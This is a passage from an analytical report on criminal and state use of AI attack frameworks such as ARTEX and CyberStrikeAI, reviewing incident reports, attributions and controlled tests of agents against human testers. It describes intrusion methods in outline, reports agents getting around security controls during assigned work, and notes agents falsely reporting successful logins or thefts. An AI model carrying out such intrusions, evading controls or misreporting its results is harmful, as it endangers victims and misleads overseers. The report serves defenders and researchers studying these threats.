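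Microsoft linked the ConnectWise intrusion to the wider campaign because IP addresses that ConnectWise had published matched addresses in Microsoft's investigations. A match within a few days is good evidence that the same party carried out both, but it does not identify that party or the program it used. Microsoft's conclusions about Storm-0940 and ARTEX therefore need separate support.

The attack disrupted many more companies than the attackers are known to have breached. In the interview *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026), ConnectWise's chief technology officer, David Raissipour, spoke of helping thousands of affected partners. Those partners lost a backup service for days, whether or not anyone had accessed their data. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had compromised existing backups or its other products.

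Many service providers also had to check their customers one by one. *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026) reports that Robert Cioffi's company, Progressive Computing in Yonkers, New York, learned of the problem on 16 October and spent several hours establishing that neither it nor its customers had been harmed. One customer had a SkyKick product, but it was a different application and had already been disabled.

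### What happened to the 2,250 tenants

The FBI described the ConnectWise case in two ways within a week. In its alert of 13 November, the FBI wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants", and a copy saved on 16 November still has this wording. *FBI warning* (2026), published on 19 November by the Kansas local news site Hays Post, reprinted much of the alert. In that version, the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants.

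The rest of the reprinted text is almost identical, apart from missing footnote numbers. The FBI therefore most likely corrected the sentence, since a local news site would have little reason to rewrite only that claim.

The later wording agrees with Microsoft's. In October, EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) already described Microsoft's finding as attempted sign-ins. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) warned that headlines about 2,250 hacked tenants went further than Microsoft had. Newsweek's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) still repeated the stronger claim on 17 November.

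The number of tenants that the attackers entered is not public. Microsoft found later activity by the intruders in "multiple" customer environments but gave no count. A sign-in attempt with a valid stolen credential will often succeed unless the customer has removed the application or something else blocks it, so the attackers may have signed in to more tenants than those where Microsoft saw further activity. They tried 2,250 tenants in a minute, so they may not have explored many of the ones they entered.

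### Privileged access in under three hours

The claim that ARTEX intrusions can gain privileged access in less than three hours also comes from Microsoft's investigation of Storm-0940. The FBI said the same of "some intrusions", but it was probably repeating Microsoft's finding rather than adding new cases, since it used the same footnote for this figure and the one for ConnectWise tenants.

Privileged access means control of an account or application that can do much more than an ordinary user, such as reading everyone's email or creating new administrators. The time to privileged access runs from when the attacker first targets the organization until the attacker has that control, which may be well before any data leaves.

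The three-hour figure applies to only some of the successful intrusions, and Microsoft wrote that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". An organization that uses the figure as a forecast would therefore be assuming that the attacker gets in. Greig reports "multiple instances" of intrusions that took under three hours, while Coker writes that they happened "often". Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate an average without the times for the other intrusions.

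The starting time is also uncertain. Microsoft can see the first suspicious request to a system it monitors, but an attacker may have prepared beforehand in places where the victim has no logs. One ARTEX campaign searched public code repositories for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. If an attacker found an administrator's key that way on Monday and used it on Friday, the victim's logs would show privileged access within seconds of the first request.

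For the same reason, a short time can reflect the victim's security more than the agents' ability. Some organizations give a single application such broad permissions that anyone who steals its credentials does not need to escalate privileges.

Human attackers could also be fast before ARTEX existed. CrowdStrike calculated that in 2024, criminals took an average of 48 minutes to get from the first compromised machine to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. That measures a different part of an intrusion, so it can't be compared directly with Microsoft's three hours, but it makes three hours look less extraordinary for a single victim. A group's ability to keep up this pace against hundreds of organizations at once, including at night and on weekends, seems newer.

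By late November, Microsoft was giving a shorter time. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) quotes the company as writing that ARTEX "can advance from reconnaissance to persistent, privileged access" within minutes. This is a claim about what the software can do, and a favourable target would be enough to make it true. *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) restated it as a report that attackers had in some cases done so. They may have, but showing that requires evidence from actual intrusions.

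### The weaknesses that attackers used

Most of the weaknesses in the FBI's alert are old and well known, and many involve a missing check. A web service may return records without requiring a login, or require one but never check whether the record belongs to that user. Other sites accept uploads from anyone, or run a visitor's input as a command. These flaws suit an agent because finding them takes many attempts but not much originality.

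Attackers also used leaked or weak credentials. Some websites included an administrator's password in the code they sent to every visitor's browser. Other attackers had stolen the settings for a company's remote-access system or guessed a weak password.

The third way in was through a trusted supplier, as at ConnectWise. The FBI lists stolen supplier logins and the abuse of links between different organizations' cloud accounts. A company that secures its own systems well can still be exposed this way, because the attacker uses a connection the company approved.

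In one network, intruders listed over 110,000 entries in the directory of users and machines. Elsewhere, intruders checked which Windows machines lacked CrowdStrike's security software, presumably to avoid detection. Intruders also stole the secret key that a Windows network uses to confirm its users' identities. With that key, an intruder can impersonate almost anyone on the network, so the damage could be severe even though security software blocked the attempts at lateral movement that the FBI lists.

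The FBI combined observations from many intrusions into one table, so it is a good guide to the range of things attackers have done with ARTEX but doesn't describe a typical attack. Most of the entries don't show how much the agents did without help.

### Microsoft's list of six groups

On 25 November Microsoft named six groups that had used ARTEX: Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. In Microsoft's naming system, "Typhoon" stands for China and "Sleet" for North Korea, while "Storm" with a number is a temporary label for a group that Microsoft is still studying.

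Salt Typhoon is the best-known group on the list. American agencies blame it for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies. The campaign came to light in 2024 and alarmed officials because it allegedly exposed the phones of senior politicians. The group's inclusion is evidence that ARTEX appeals to experienced spies as well as beginners. Such a group can break into networks without ARTEX, but using it can save time on routine work and make the group's activity harder to distinguish from that of the thousands of others who have the tool.

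According to Greig, the two Typhoon groups were using ARTEX for reconnaissance and for attacks on login details and web applications. These are early stages of an intrusion, and a group can look for weaknesses in many networks without getting into any of them. The list is therefore better evidence of who has adopted ARTEX than of what they have achieved with it.

Faisal places Storm-3358 among the "Chinese-nexus" groups, though Microsoft had described it as financially motivated. Both descriptions can be true, because a criminal gang may work from China without working for its government. But news reports about state hackers sometimes use a single label for all six groups.

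Microsoft also said that defenders can recognize ARTEX most reliably by its behaviour. It sends many different requests in a short time, then tries variations or moves to the next stage faster than a person could. It does not hide its activity by default, and some of the tools it runs leave recognizable traces, though attackers can change these and their IP addresses.

Such behaviour is strong evidence of automation but weaker evidence of ARTEX specifically. Another framework that connects similar models to the same scanners, such as CyberStrikeAI, could produce much the same traffic. An investigator can be more confident after finding something specific to ARTEX, such as its labels in a victim's logs or an ARTEX console at the attacking address, which is what CrowdStrike had in South Korea.

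To identify the group behind an intrusion, investigators usually compare its servers, targets, methods and working habits with those from earlier intrusions. Much of Microsoft's evidence for this comes from its own customers, so outsiders cannot fully check its conclusions. A shared framework could also make identification harder in future. If the agents choose the commands, unrelated groups using the same model may start to look alike, and the habits that once identified a group will appear less often.

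Reports give less detail about other targets. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) lists financial institutions in India, the British domain registrar 123 Reg and the European Commission among the targets of ARTEX campaigns. Greig adds financial institutions in Japan. Bureau of AI's list mixes targets with victims, so an organization's inclusion does not necessarily mean it was breached.

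### The breach at American spy agencies

On 24 November The New York Times reported that intruders had broken into a computer system used by the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies. The Straits Times republished the article as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The system analyses open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercial sources such as social media, satellite images and data sold by companies. None of this is classified, but a collection of it could reveal what the agencies were interested in.

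Two specialist outlets followed within hours. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, confirmed the breach through an unnamed source. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cited one person who confirmed the breach and another who said the problem was over. The evidence for the breach is therefore strong, even if some reporters shared sources, but the evidence linking it to ARTEX is weaker.

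| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Intruders entered an unclassified system | Unnamed people, in all three reports |
| Classified systems were unaffected | Unnamed people, in all three reports |
| The breach caused no disruption to critical capabilities | An unnamed ODNI official, in The Straits Times |
| The intruders used ARTEX | Some of the unnamed people in The Straits Times; DiMolfetta also reported it as an allegation |
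| China may be responsible | Two of the unnamed people in The Straits Times, as a suspicion |

The CIA declined to comment. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) notes that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed the use of ARTEX or named a culprit, and that nobody had published how the intruders got in. Without technical details, other investigators cannot compare this breach with known ARTEX cases.

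Investigators did not know who was responsible, but the two people said early signs pointed to China, including the use of ARTEX. The use of ARTEX is weak evidence on its own, since anyone could install it. The investigators may have better evidence that they have not disclosed.

That same month, intruders got into an FBI database of criminal records, and the Department of Agriculture took some internal applications offline after an incident. The Straits Times describes both events without connecting them to ARTEX.

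### The outages of mid-November

Many people first heard of ARTEX during a week of technical failures in the United States. Microsoft 365 had a widespread outage on 12 November. On the 13th, the day the FBI issued its alert, a fault stopped flights across the country for hours. Large banks had problems on the 16th. On the 17th, the National Security Agency confirmed that some of its internal systems were down.

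A post about the alert from the FBI's Dallas office then drew more than 5 million views on X, and some readers connected it with the outages. The FBI replied that it had released the alert because people needed to protect themselves as the year ended.

Newsweek reported on 17 November that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX. The causes they had identified were ordinary, such as faulty network equipment for the flight disruptions and scheduled maintenance at the National Security Agency. A week later, according to The Straits Times, officials and companies were still saying that cyberattacks had not caused the disruptions.

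At least one real attack happened the same week, which made the confusion easier. Hackers exploited a flaw in Optimizely, which companies use to test changes to their web pages, to put malicious code on sites belonging to at least 178 organizations. Newsweek mentions no evidence that ARTEX was involved.

### Failed attacks and unseen cases

Nobody has published a success rate for attacks with ARTEX. Microsoft says Storm-0940 targeted "hundreds" of organizations and gained privileged access at "many" of them. That could mean 30 of 600 organizations, a rate of 5%, or 120 of 300, a rate of 40%. Microsoft is better placed than most to count failures because it runs the login system the attackers targeted. If ARTEX sends a few thousand unusual requests to a small company's website and fails to break in, the company will probably never know that ARTEX was used.

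Case reports also can't show whether ARTEX has increased the total number of intrusions. Storm-0940 would have attacked somebody in October with or without ARTEX, and so would many of the thieves. To estimate the effect, researchers would need three numbers that aren't available: how many intrusions usually happen in a month, how many involved ARTEX, and how many of the attackers who used ARTEX would otherwise have used something else.

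The number of known cases would have risen in October even if attackers had changed nothing, because security companies learned from CrowdStrike's report what to look for. Before the report, an investigator who saw a burst of automated requests had no particular reason to suspect ARTEX. After it was published, some companies could also go back through old logs and identify ARTEX in attacks that had puzzled them. The FBI dates the first malicious use to August, but that date may move earlier as more old attacks are identified.

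Many automated alerts don't come from attackers. CrowdStrike said in an interview with 방 (2026), *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"*, that over six months its software had raised more alerts about AI agents getting around security controls while doing their assigned work than about people. Some of these agents belonged to CrowdStrike's own customers. An investigator who treats machine-like speed as proof of an attack could mistake a colleague's AI assistant for an attacker.

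CrowdStrike also called the known AI attacks the tip of the iceberg. It may be right, but it has no way of measuring undetected attacks, and it sells protection against them. Each security company sees mainly attacks on its own customers, who can afford its products and have installed them. The intruders who searched a network for machines without CrowdStrike's software were looking for places where CrowdStrike would not see them.

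## Incident reports: how CyberStrikeAI has been used

Attackers were using CyberStrikeAI before ARTEX existed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) mentions an earlier campaign against FortiGate firewalls, which the site covered in March, four months before ARTEX's release. Fewer reports describe attacks with CyberStrikeAI than with ARTEX, but they give more detail on what happens after an attacker gets in.

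### How CyberStrikeAI differs from ARTEX

CyberStrikeAI is written in Go, like Autumn-27's ARTEX, and operators install it on their own servers. The operator enters an objective in a web console, and the program divides it into steps for several cooperating agents. *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), an article on the security news site Decipher, describes how, when a tool fails, an agent reads its output, changes a setting and tries again without asking the operator.

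ARTEX's agents also cooperate and correct themselves. The programs differ most clearly in what they offer after a break-in. CyberStrikeAI has built-in functions for managing web shells and for command and control, while ARTEX operators have to add separate programs to direct compromised machines. A CyberStrikeAI operator can find a weakness, exploit it and control the victim's server from a single console.

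ARTEX itself does little to make a compromised machine contact the operator's server afterwards, although a remote-control program on that server might. CyberStrikeAI has built-in command and control that relies on such contact, so a victim's records are more likely to lead investigators to its console.

CyberStrikeAI's developers also paid more attention to supervision, at least in how they described the product, whereas ARTEX skips its own approval step. The Hacker News quotes their description of a workspace that combines "planning, execution, human oversight, evidence, and replay". An honest tester needs such features to explain to a client what the agents did and why. But an attacker can ignore these features, and the detailed records they keep can incriminate an attacker whose server is exposed.

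Decipher calls the two programs similar but does not compare their designs. To find out whether the differences affect results, researchers would have to run both programs with the same model against the same target.

### The break-in at an internet provider

The most detailed account of an attack with CyberStrikeAI is Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026). It describes AI-assisted break-ins on servers running the Linux operating system. The main victim was an internet provider that Microsoft did not name.

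The intruders entered through a custom application on one of the provider's servers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) and Decipher together give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before the first recovered command | Any preparation, of unknown length |
| First recovered commands | Checks of the server, the account and its restrictions, then of files that handle database access |
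| About 7 minutes after the first recovered command | Queries of subscriber records |
| By 13 minutes | Web shells on three peer servers (others on the provider's network) |
| Within minutes of failed outbound connections | A relay through another of the provider's servers |
| A few hours after the first recovered contact with the console | Containment |

The subscriber records held names, addresses, telephone numbers, account numbers and details of customers' equipment. They were on a different machine, but the application had credentials to log in because it needed access to them. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) explains that the intruders recovered those credentials and queried the records through the application's code. The speed of the intrusion therefore partly reflects how the provider had set up its systems.

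The queries began at the seven-minute mark, which may have been well before a large theft. The operation first examined how the database was organized, then counted records and looked at samples before combining subscriber details from several services. Decipher may be right that AI attack frameworks shorten the time between a break-in and the removal of data, but the published timeline does not show when data left the provider's network, or how much.

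Meanwhile, the operation found a web page on a connected server that accepted uploaded files. It used the page to plant a web shell, then did the same on other servers. Thirteen minutes is well under CrowdStrike's 48-minute average for 2024 but far longer than the fastest time it has recorded, though the measurements may not start at exactly the same point.

Some of the compromised servers could not connect directly to the intruders' external server, so the intruders found another server with different network access and passed traffic through it. They were still collecting data while they built this relay and spread to other servers.

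The seven- and 13-minute figures start at the first command investigators recovered, so they leave out any preparation, as does Microsoft's three-hour figure for ARTEX. The application was custom software, so a ready-made attack was less likely to exist, and a person or an agent may have spent minutes or weeks looking for the flaw.

Unlike the 13 minutes, the period of a few hours is counted from the first recovered contact with the attacker's console, so subtracting one from the other would not show how long defenders took to respond after the intruders reached the other servers.

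### Signs of an agent and signs of a person

The provider's compromised servers had contacted an address where a CyberStrikeAI console was running at the time. This is strong evidence that the attacker had the program and good evidence that it played some part in the intrusion. It does not show which actions the agents chose, and Microsoft wrote that the link does not show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities".

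When database logins failed, the intruders changed the account, the service name or the route. They also fixed a small program for extracting addresses from text, which had trouble with capital letters, spacing and entries that contained several addresses. After one failed probe of a database, they increased the waiting time from six seconds to eight and slightly changed how they read the reply.

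The many different repairs, each suited to a particular error, are more typical of an agent than of a fixed script. Several tasks also overlapped, which makes it less likely that one person was typing everything by hand.

None of this rules out a person. Programmers make the same repairs every day, and an attacker with a coding assistant can make them quickly. At one point the operation tested a new tool on a simulated reply before using it on the provider's equipment, as either a careful programmer or a language model that had learned from such programmers would do.

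The evidence of human direction is weaker. The first commands targeted the parts of the application that handled database access, without a broad survey of the server. The operator may have asked for customer data or already known the application. But a model with a general instruction to find valuable information might have issued the same commands.

A person presumably also set up the server and chose the provider, or at least approved a list of targets that included it. These decisions show that someone was responsible for the attack, but not how closely that person followed it. The best evidence of that would be the operator's typed instructions, like those Check Point read in the exposed ARTEX databases. Microsoft said it could not tell how the work was divided, which suggests that it did not have a complete set of such instructions.

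According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft concluded that AI sped up the cycle of failing and adjusting, but that the evidence did not establish full autonomy. Decipher goes further, saying the operation "autonomously configured" the relay, though it allows that a person may have guided the attack. Microsoft's conclusion is safer, because the relay would look the same on the provider's network whether an agent or a person had decided to build it.

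### Seven similar intrusions

Microsoft's report also covers seven other intrusions, which Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, calls likely AI-enabled. ThreatRoundup lists the targets as one government organization, one retailer, one national rail operator, a telecommunications and payments provider, a web hosting company, a business school and a university. Geller describes them as "governments, retailers, railroads and other infrastructure operators", and the plurals make the group sound larger than it was.

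These attackers entered through several kinds of web and business software, then moved towards login systems and business data. Some of their queries were about gift cards, which thieves can spend or resell more easily than most stolen records.

Microsoft grouped the seven with the internet provider because the intruders labelled their tasks similarly, wrote commands in a similar style and kept up the same rapid cycle of failure and repair. It could not connect them to a single console, operator or campaign, and did not confirm that any of them involved CyberStrikeAI.

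The task labels are probably the best of these signs of AI use, since a person working by hand has little reason to number every small job. But they may not show which program was used, because ARTEX leaves labels too, and two frameworks that use the same model may write similar commands. Microsoft's report is therefore evidence that eight intrusions probably involved AI, but it is evidence of CyberStrikeAI's use in only one of them.

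### The 44 agents and the Japanese targets

Researchers got a better view of CyberStrikeAI at work in October, when TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. One was running CyberStrikeAI with 44 agents. According to The Hacker News' October article, these agents divided up the whole attack, from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. The platform could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

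One model can fill all 44 roles in turn, so the number of roles is a poor measure of the framework's capability. A framework with 44 narrow roles may work better than one with five broad roles, or it may only pass more messages between them. TrendAI could not tell which models the operator had connected.

Over a short period in October, the platform carried out what TrendAI calls "validation activity" against at least 19 organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator had also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In security testing, validation means checking whether a suspected weakness is real, which can involve a break-in but doesn't have to. "Targets" therefore describes the 19 organizations better than "victims".

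Each organization had a report in the same format, with an index of the evidence. The researchers believed the platform had produced these reports through a structured process, and that they were not an operator's notes. The reports are stronger evidence of automation than the timings at the internet provider because they come from the attacker's own server. The platform's developers presumably intended testers to give such reports to their clients, but an attacker could use them to choose the easiest target or sell the information to another criminal.

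The other two servers are a useful comparison, because their operators relied less on AI:

| Server | Role of AI | Period in 2026 | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CyberStrikeAI | 44 agents automated the workflow | A short period in October | Validation activity against at least 19 organizations |
| Human-led attack | A language model helped with planning and building tools | 24 days in August and September | Theft of land and business records, Windows credentials and email data |
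| Experienced operator | AI helped to develop tools and scripts | January to October | At least six campaigns against network equipment and business servers |

The clearest case of theft came from the human-led attack, in which the intruder got into a mapping server that still had its default login details. Three servers are too few to show that people steal more than agents do, and the human-led campaign may have had more time. Still, the comparison is a reason not to judge an operation's harm by how automated it is.

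TrendAI found no evidence that the three servers belonged to the same operator. It concluded that AI had given attackers more workers, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". In its view, attackers could now try thousands of doors at once. The default login details on the mapping server are consistent with this conclusion, because anyone who found them could exploit them without AI.

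### The campaign against education bodies

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a campaign in November against education organizations in several African and Latin American countries. After the attackers broke in, CyberStrikeAI helped them get from reconnaissance inside the network to full control of the domain, the system an organization uses to manage its Windows accounts and machines. An intruder with that control can read almost any file on the network, create new accounts or lock everyone else out.

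Kaspersky's researchers wrote that in this scheme the implant (the program left on a compromised machine) "ceases to be a simple tool for executing the operator's commands". An ordinary implant waits for a command from a person, runs it and returns the output. If an agent reads that output and chooses the next command, the operator can leave the intrusion running and check the results later.

The campaign Kaspersky reported helps answer a question left open by the ARTEX reports: how useful a framework is for lateral movement. The attackers gained control of the domain with CyberStrikeAI's help, which makes this the best published case of the framework being useful late in an intrusion. According to The Hacker News' summary, the program allowed the attackers to make this progress, so a person may still have made the important decisions.

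The result may also depend on how well the victims are defended. Schools and universities often have small security teams, old machines and thousands of users who come and go each year. An agent that can take over such a network might still fail against a bank that closely monitors its administrators' accounts.

The same Hacker News article also makes the general claim that attackers use CyberStrikeAI to automate intrusions at scale, and links to a report on Google's findings about hackers and AI agents. It does not describe what Google found about CyberStrikeAI, and two neighbouring links in the same sentence lead to pages about ARTEX. The sentence is therefore weak evidence for any further CyberStrikeAI incident.

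### Whether the frameworks have become "key tools"

Decipher opens its article of 2 December by saying that attackers have adopted AI attack frameworks such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI "as key tools in their operations". It supports this mainly with the break-in at the internet provider and the FBI's alert about ARTEX. The evidence that attackers have adopted these frameworks is much better than the evidence that the frameworks are key tools.

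Microsoft, TrendAI and Kaspersky each found CyberStrikeAI in a different operation through their own investigations. For ARTEX, Microsoft alone has named six groups, and CrowdStrike and Check Point have examined attackers' servers. A variety of attackers have almost certainly used each program.

CISA's statement, as Greig quotes it, refers to "numerous" incidents but does not break them down by program, so CyberStrikeAI could account for many of them or very few. Greig also mentions recent cyber incidents at several federal departments, including Defense and the Treasury. These are background to CISA's warning and should not be counted as attacks that used the framework unless investigators find a connection.

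CyberStrikeAI's importance to these operations is harder to establish. The operation on the server with 44 agents would probably have gone much worse without it, because the platform ran the whole workflow. At the internet provider, nobody outside the operation knows how much of the work it did. It clearly helped in the education campaign, but a skilled intruder might have reached the same accounts with older tools.

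Other attackers have managed without a framework. The experienced operator in TrendAI's study ran at least six campaigns with AI in a much smaller role, and Storm-0940 was breaking into accounts long before it had ARTEX. A framework may let such groups attack more organizations in the same time. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's view that attackers also pursue a greater variety of attack paths. A tool that saves labour in this way could be key to a large campaign, even if it adds little to any single break-in.

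No published case shows ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI being used together in one intrusion. In the closest case, the attacker at the internet provider used both on the same infrastructure. During the month before Microsoft's report, that attacker replaced the CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX called Hounded. According to ThreatRoundup, Microsoft thinks this alone does not connect the attacker to other ARTEX activity.

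Censys found 70 servers with both programs in early November. Their operators could have used the two together, compared them, or installed one and forgotten to remove the other. Scans of the server from the internet provider's case might also find one program in October and the other in December. Someone adding up each framework's consoles over several months would then count one attacker twice.

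The switch to ARTEX is also relevant to Decipher's claim, because an attacker who found CyberStrikeAI essential would probably not have replaced it so soon. ThreatBook's withdrawal of the code may have encouraged the change, but forks were still available and an installed copy could have kept working. The attacker may have wanted a framework without caring much which one, in which case AI attack frameworks could be key tools as a group even though no single program is.

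The internet provider's case shows that such intrusions can happen, but not how often they do, especially since researchers chose to publish it because it was unusual. The seven similar intrusions can't establish the frequency either, because Microsoft grouped them together for showing signs of AI.

Suppose a security company found eight intrusions like these in a given period. Frameworks would have played a part in 0.8% of its cases if it had investigated 1,000 intrusions, and 40% if it had investigated only 20. Both totals are invented, but the published reports are compatible with either, and Decipher's claim would sound very different in each case.

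A company that responds to many attacks could supply the missing total by reviewing every intrusion it handled over several months, including those with no sign of AI. It would need to report how many it could connect to a framework and how strong the evidence was for each. It should count cases where a framework's console was found at the attacking address separately from those where the only evidence was the attack's apparent speed.

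## Controlled tests and dissenting observers: how much the AI adds

People who warn about AI attack frameworks usually claim that the frameworks speed up attacks, let unskilled people carry them out, and work with little human help. Cisco Talos makes the first two claims in the summary of its report on ARTEX. Researchers have tested such claims by giving agents and people the same task, or by running the same agents under different conditions.

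### AI agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in everyday use. They paid ten professional testers $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran six existing AI agents and a new one of their own, ARTEMIS.

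ARTEMIS has no connection with ARTEX, but its design is similar. A supervisor model divides the work among other agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models. The researchers scored valid findings for severity and technical difficulty:

| Place | Participant | Submissions | Valid findings | Score |
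|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human tester | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human tester | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second, and its rank depended little on how the researchers scored the findings. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty or on the number of valid findings.

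The ARTEMIS version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the paper's abstract gives for a professional. The abstract also quotes $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but the version at that price came seventh. It still cost less per valid finding, roughly $30 against $66, though someone would have had to weed out its five false findings.

Eight of the ten people submitted no false findings. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. The agents in Check Point's databases made a similar mistake when they reported cryptocurrency thefts that had not happened.

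ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten human testers found a serious weakness in a remote-control product that ARTEMIS missed. But both versions broke into an old server that the testers had given up on because their browsers wouldn't load its page.

The conditions were easier than a real attack in one important way, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. With ten people and one run of each ARTEMIS version, the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat.

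### Newer models and ARTEX itself

The ARTEMIS models date from 2025, and later ones can do much more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July, their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

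AISI also reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this network in six of ten attempts. It completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

Kimi K3's single success matters because its developer planned to publish the weights, as DeepSeek does. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, concludes that automated attacks on weakly defended company networks no longer require one of a few closed models.

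The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live Windows network and scored them from the network's logs. According to its report, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Claude Mythos gained administrator control every time it started with an employee's stolen credentials. It was also the only model to do so from outside the network without credentials. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, from the family of models that the FBI found most often on attackers' ARTEX installations, got into the network but no further. However, the models in this test had no framework to help them.

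Tracebit tested a fork of ARTEX with six recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents started with limited access to a copy of a company's Amazon cloud account and reached a confirmed objective in 58 of 60 runs. This is much better evidence that ARTEX can complete an attack than anything in its code. However, Tracebit had built the account so that an intruder could gain higher privileges or reach protected data.

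### What the framework contributes

Booz Allen found that an attack harness, the kind of software ARTEX is, can matter as much as the model. With a harness, a Claude Sonnet model rivalled Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes this as closing a 67-point gap, but that number is the difference between the two models' scores without a harness. Booz Allen gave no score for Sonnet with a harness. The firm also had a commercial interest, since it released a product for disrupting AI attacks alongside the report.

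Another test makes specialized frameworks look less valuable. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them, including CyberStrikeAI, on 22 web security exercises. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 out of 130 points, and the best framework scored 88. Two ordinary coding agents with simple instructions scored 72 and 69. CyberStrikeAI solved none of the four hardest exercises, and reducing its set of tools made little difference. The test used an early version of CyberStrikeAI with an older DeepSeek model, so the framework may do better now.

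These results conflict less than they seem to, because a coding agent is also a harness. Booz Allen compared a model with a harness to models without one, while Peng and colleagues compared different harnesses.

The length of the task also seems to matter. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5 did about as well in a simple agent as in ARTEMIS on a set of short exercises. But on the university network, GPT-5 outscored five of the ten people when it ran in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in the simple agent. A framework that keeps notes and divides up the work probably helps most when there are thousands of machines to examine.

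An attacker who couldn't get ARTEX might therefore manage quite well with a coding agent, as some already do. Refusals might be a bigger obstacle than the loss of ARTEX's features. Claude Code and another agent refused to take part in the university test, although the same underlying models didn't refuse when ARTEMIS used them.

### Why laboratory success rates do not apply to companies

Tracebit repeated its test after adding nine traps to the cloud account, including a fake security report that described real weaknesses as decoys. The agents then reached an objective in 11 of 59 runs, so their success rate fell from 97% to 19% with the same fork and models. Tracebit sells decoys and designed these traps, so other companies' decoys may work less well, but the drop shows how much a success rate depends on the target.

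People who build test networks normally make sure there is a way through, but a real company may have no weakness that the agents can reach. UK AISI and CAISI note that their network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Booz Allen's network had sensors that recorded the attack, but the company's description of its method doesn't mention anyone trying to remove the intruder.

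Suppose a hypothetical agent takes over 60% of test networks. If only one company in ten has a comparable weakness, and defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, its success rate against real companies falls to 3%. An operator with 1,000 targets would still break into 30 companies.

Laboratory tests can also understate how much AI helps attackers. Tests usually limit time or tokens, while an attacker can leave agents running for weeks and drop difficult targets for easier ones. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real use.

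### Speed and the number of attacks

In the university test, the best human tester made 13 valid findings in ten hours and the better version of ARTEMIS made nine, usually with longer gaps between submissions. The test therefore does not show that agents are faster than skilled people. Agents are often very fast at individual steps, but following false leads can use up the time they save.

There is better evidence that agents let one operator do more at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents in parallel and sent one to investigate as soon as a scan found something interesting, whereas one human tester noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. It is also much easier for an attacker to pay for more agents than to recruit more accomplices.

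The total number of attacks may be rising too, but the evidence is mostly testimony. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that his team was seeing more active attacks than ever. John Hultquist of Google said that companies that respond to attacks were at capacity and some were turning work away. Both are well placed to notice an increase, but their employers sell security services, and neither gave a figure for AI's share.

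### The skill an attacker needs

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, tested the claim about skill twice and got very different results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial for AISI in which 157 people were given hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

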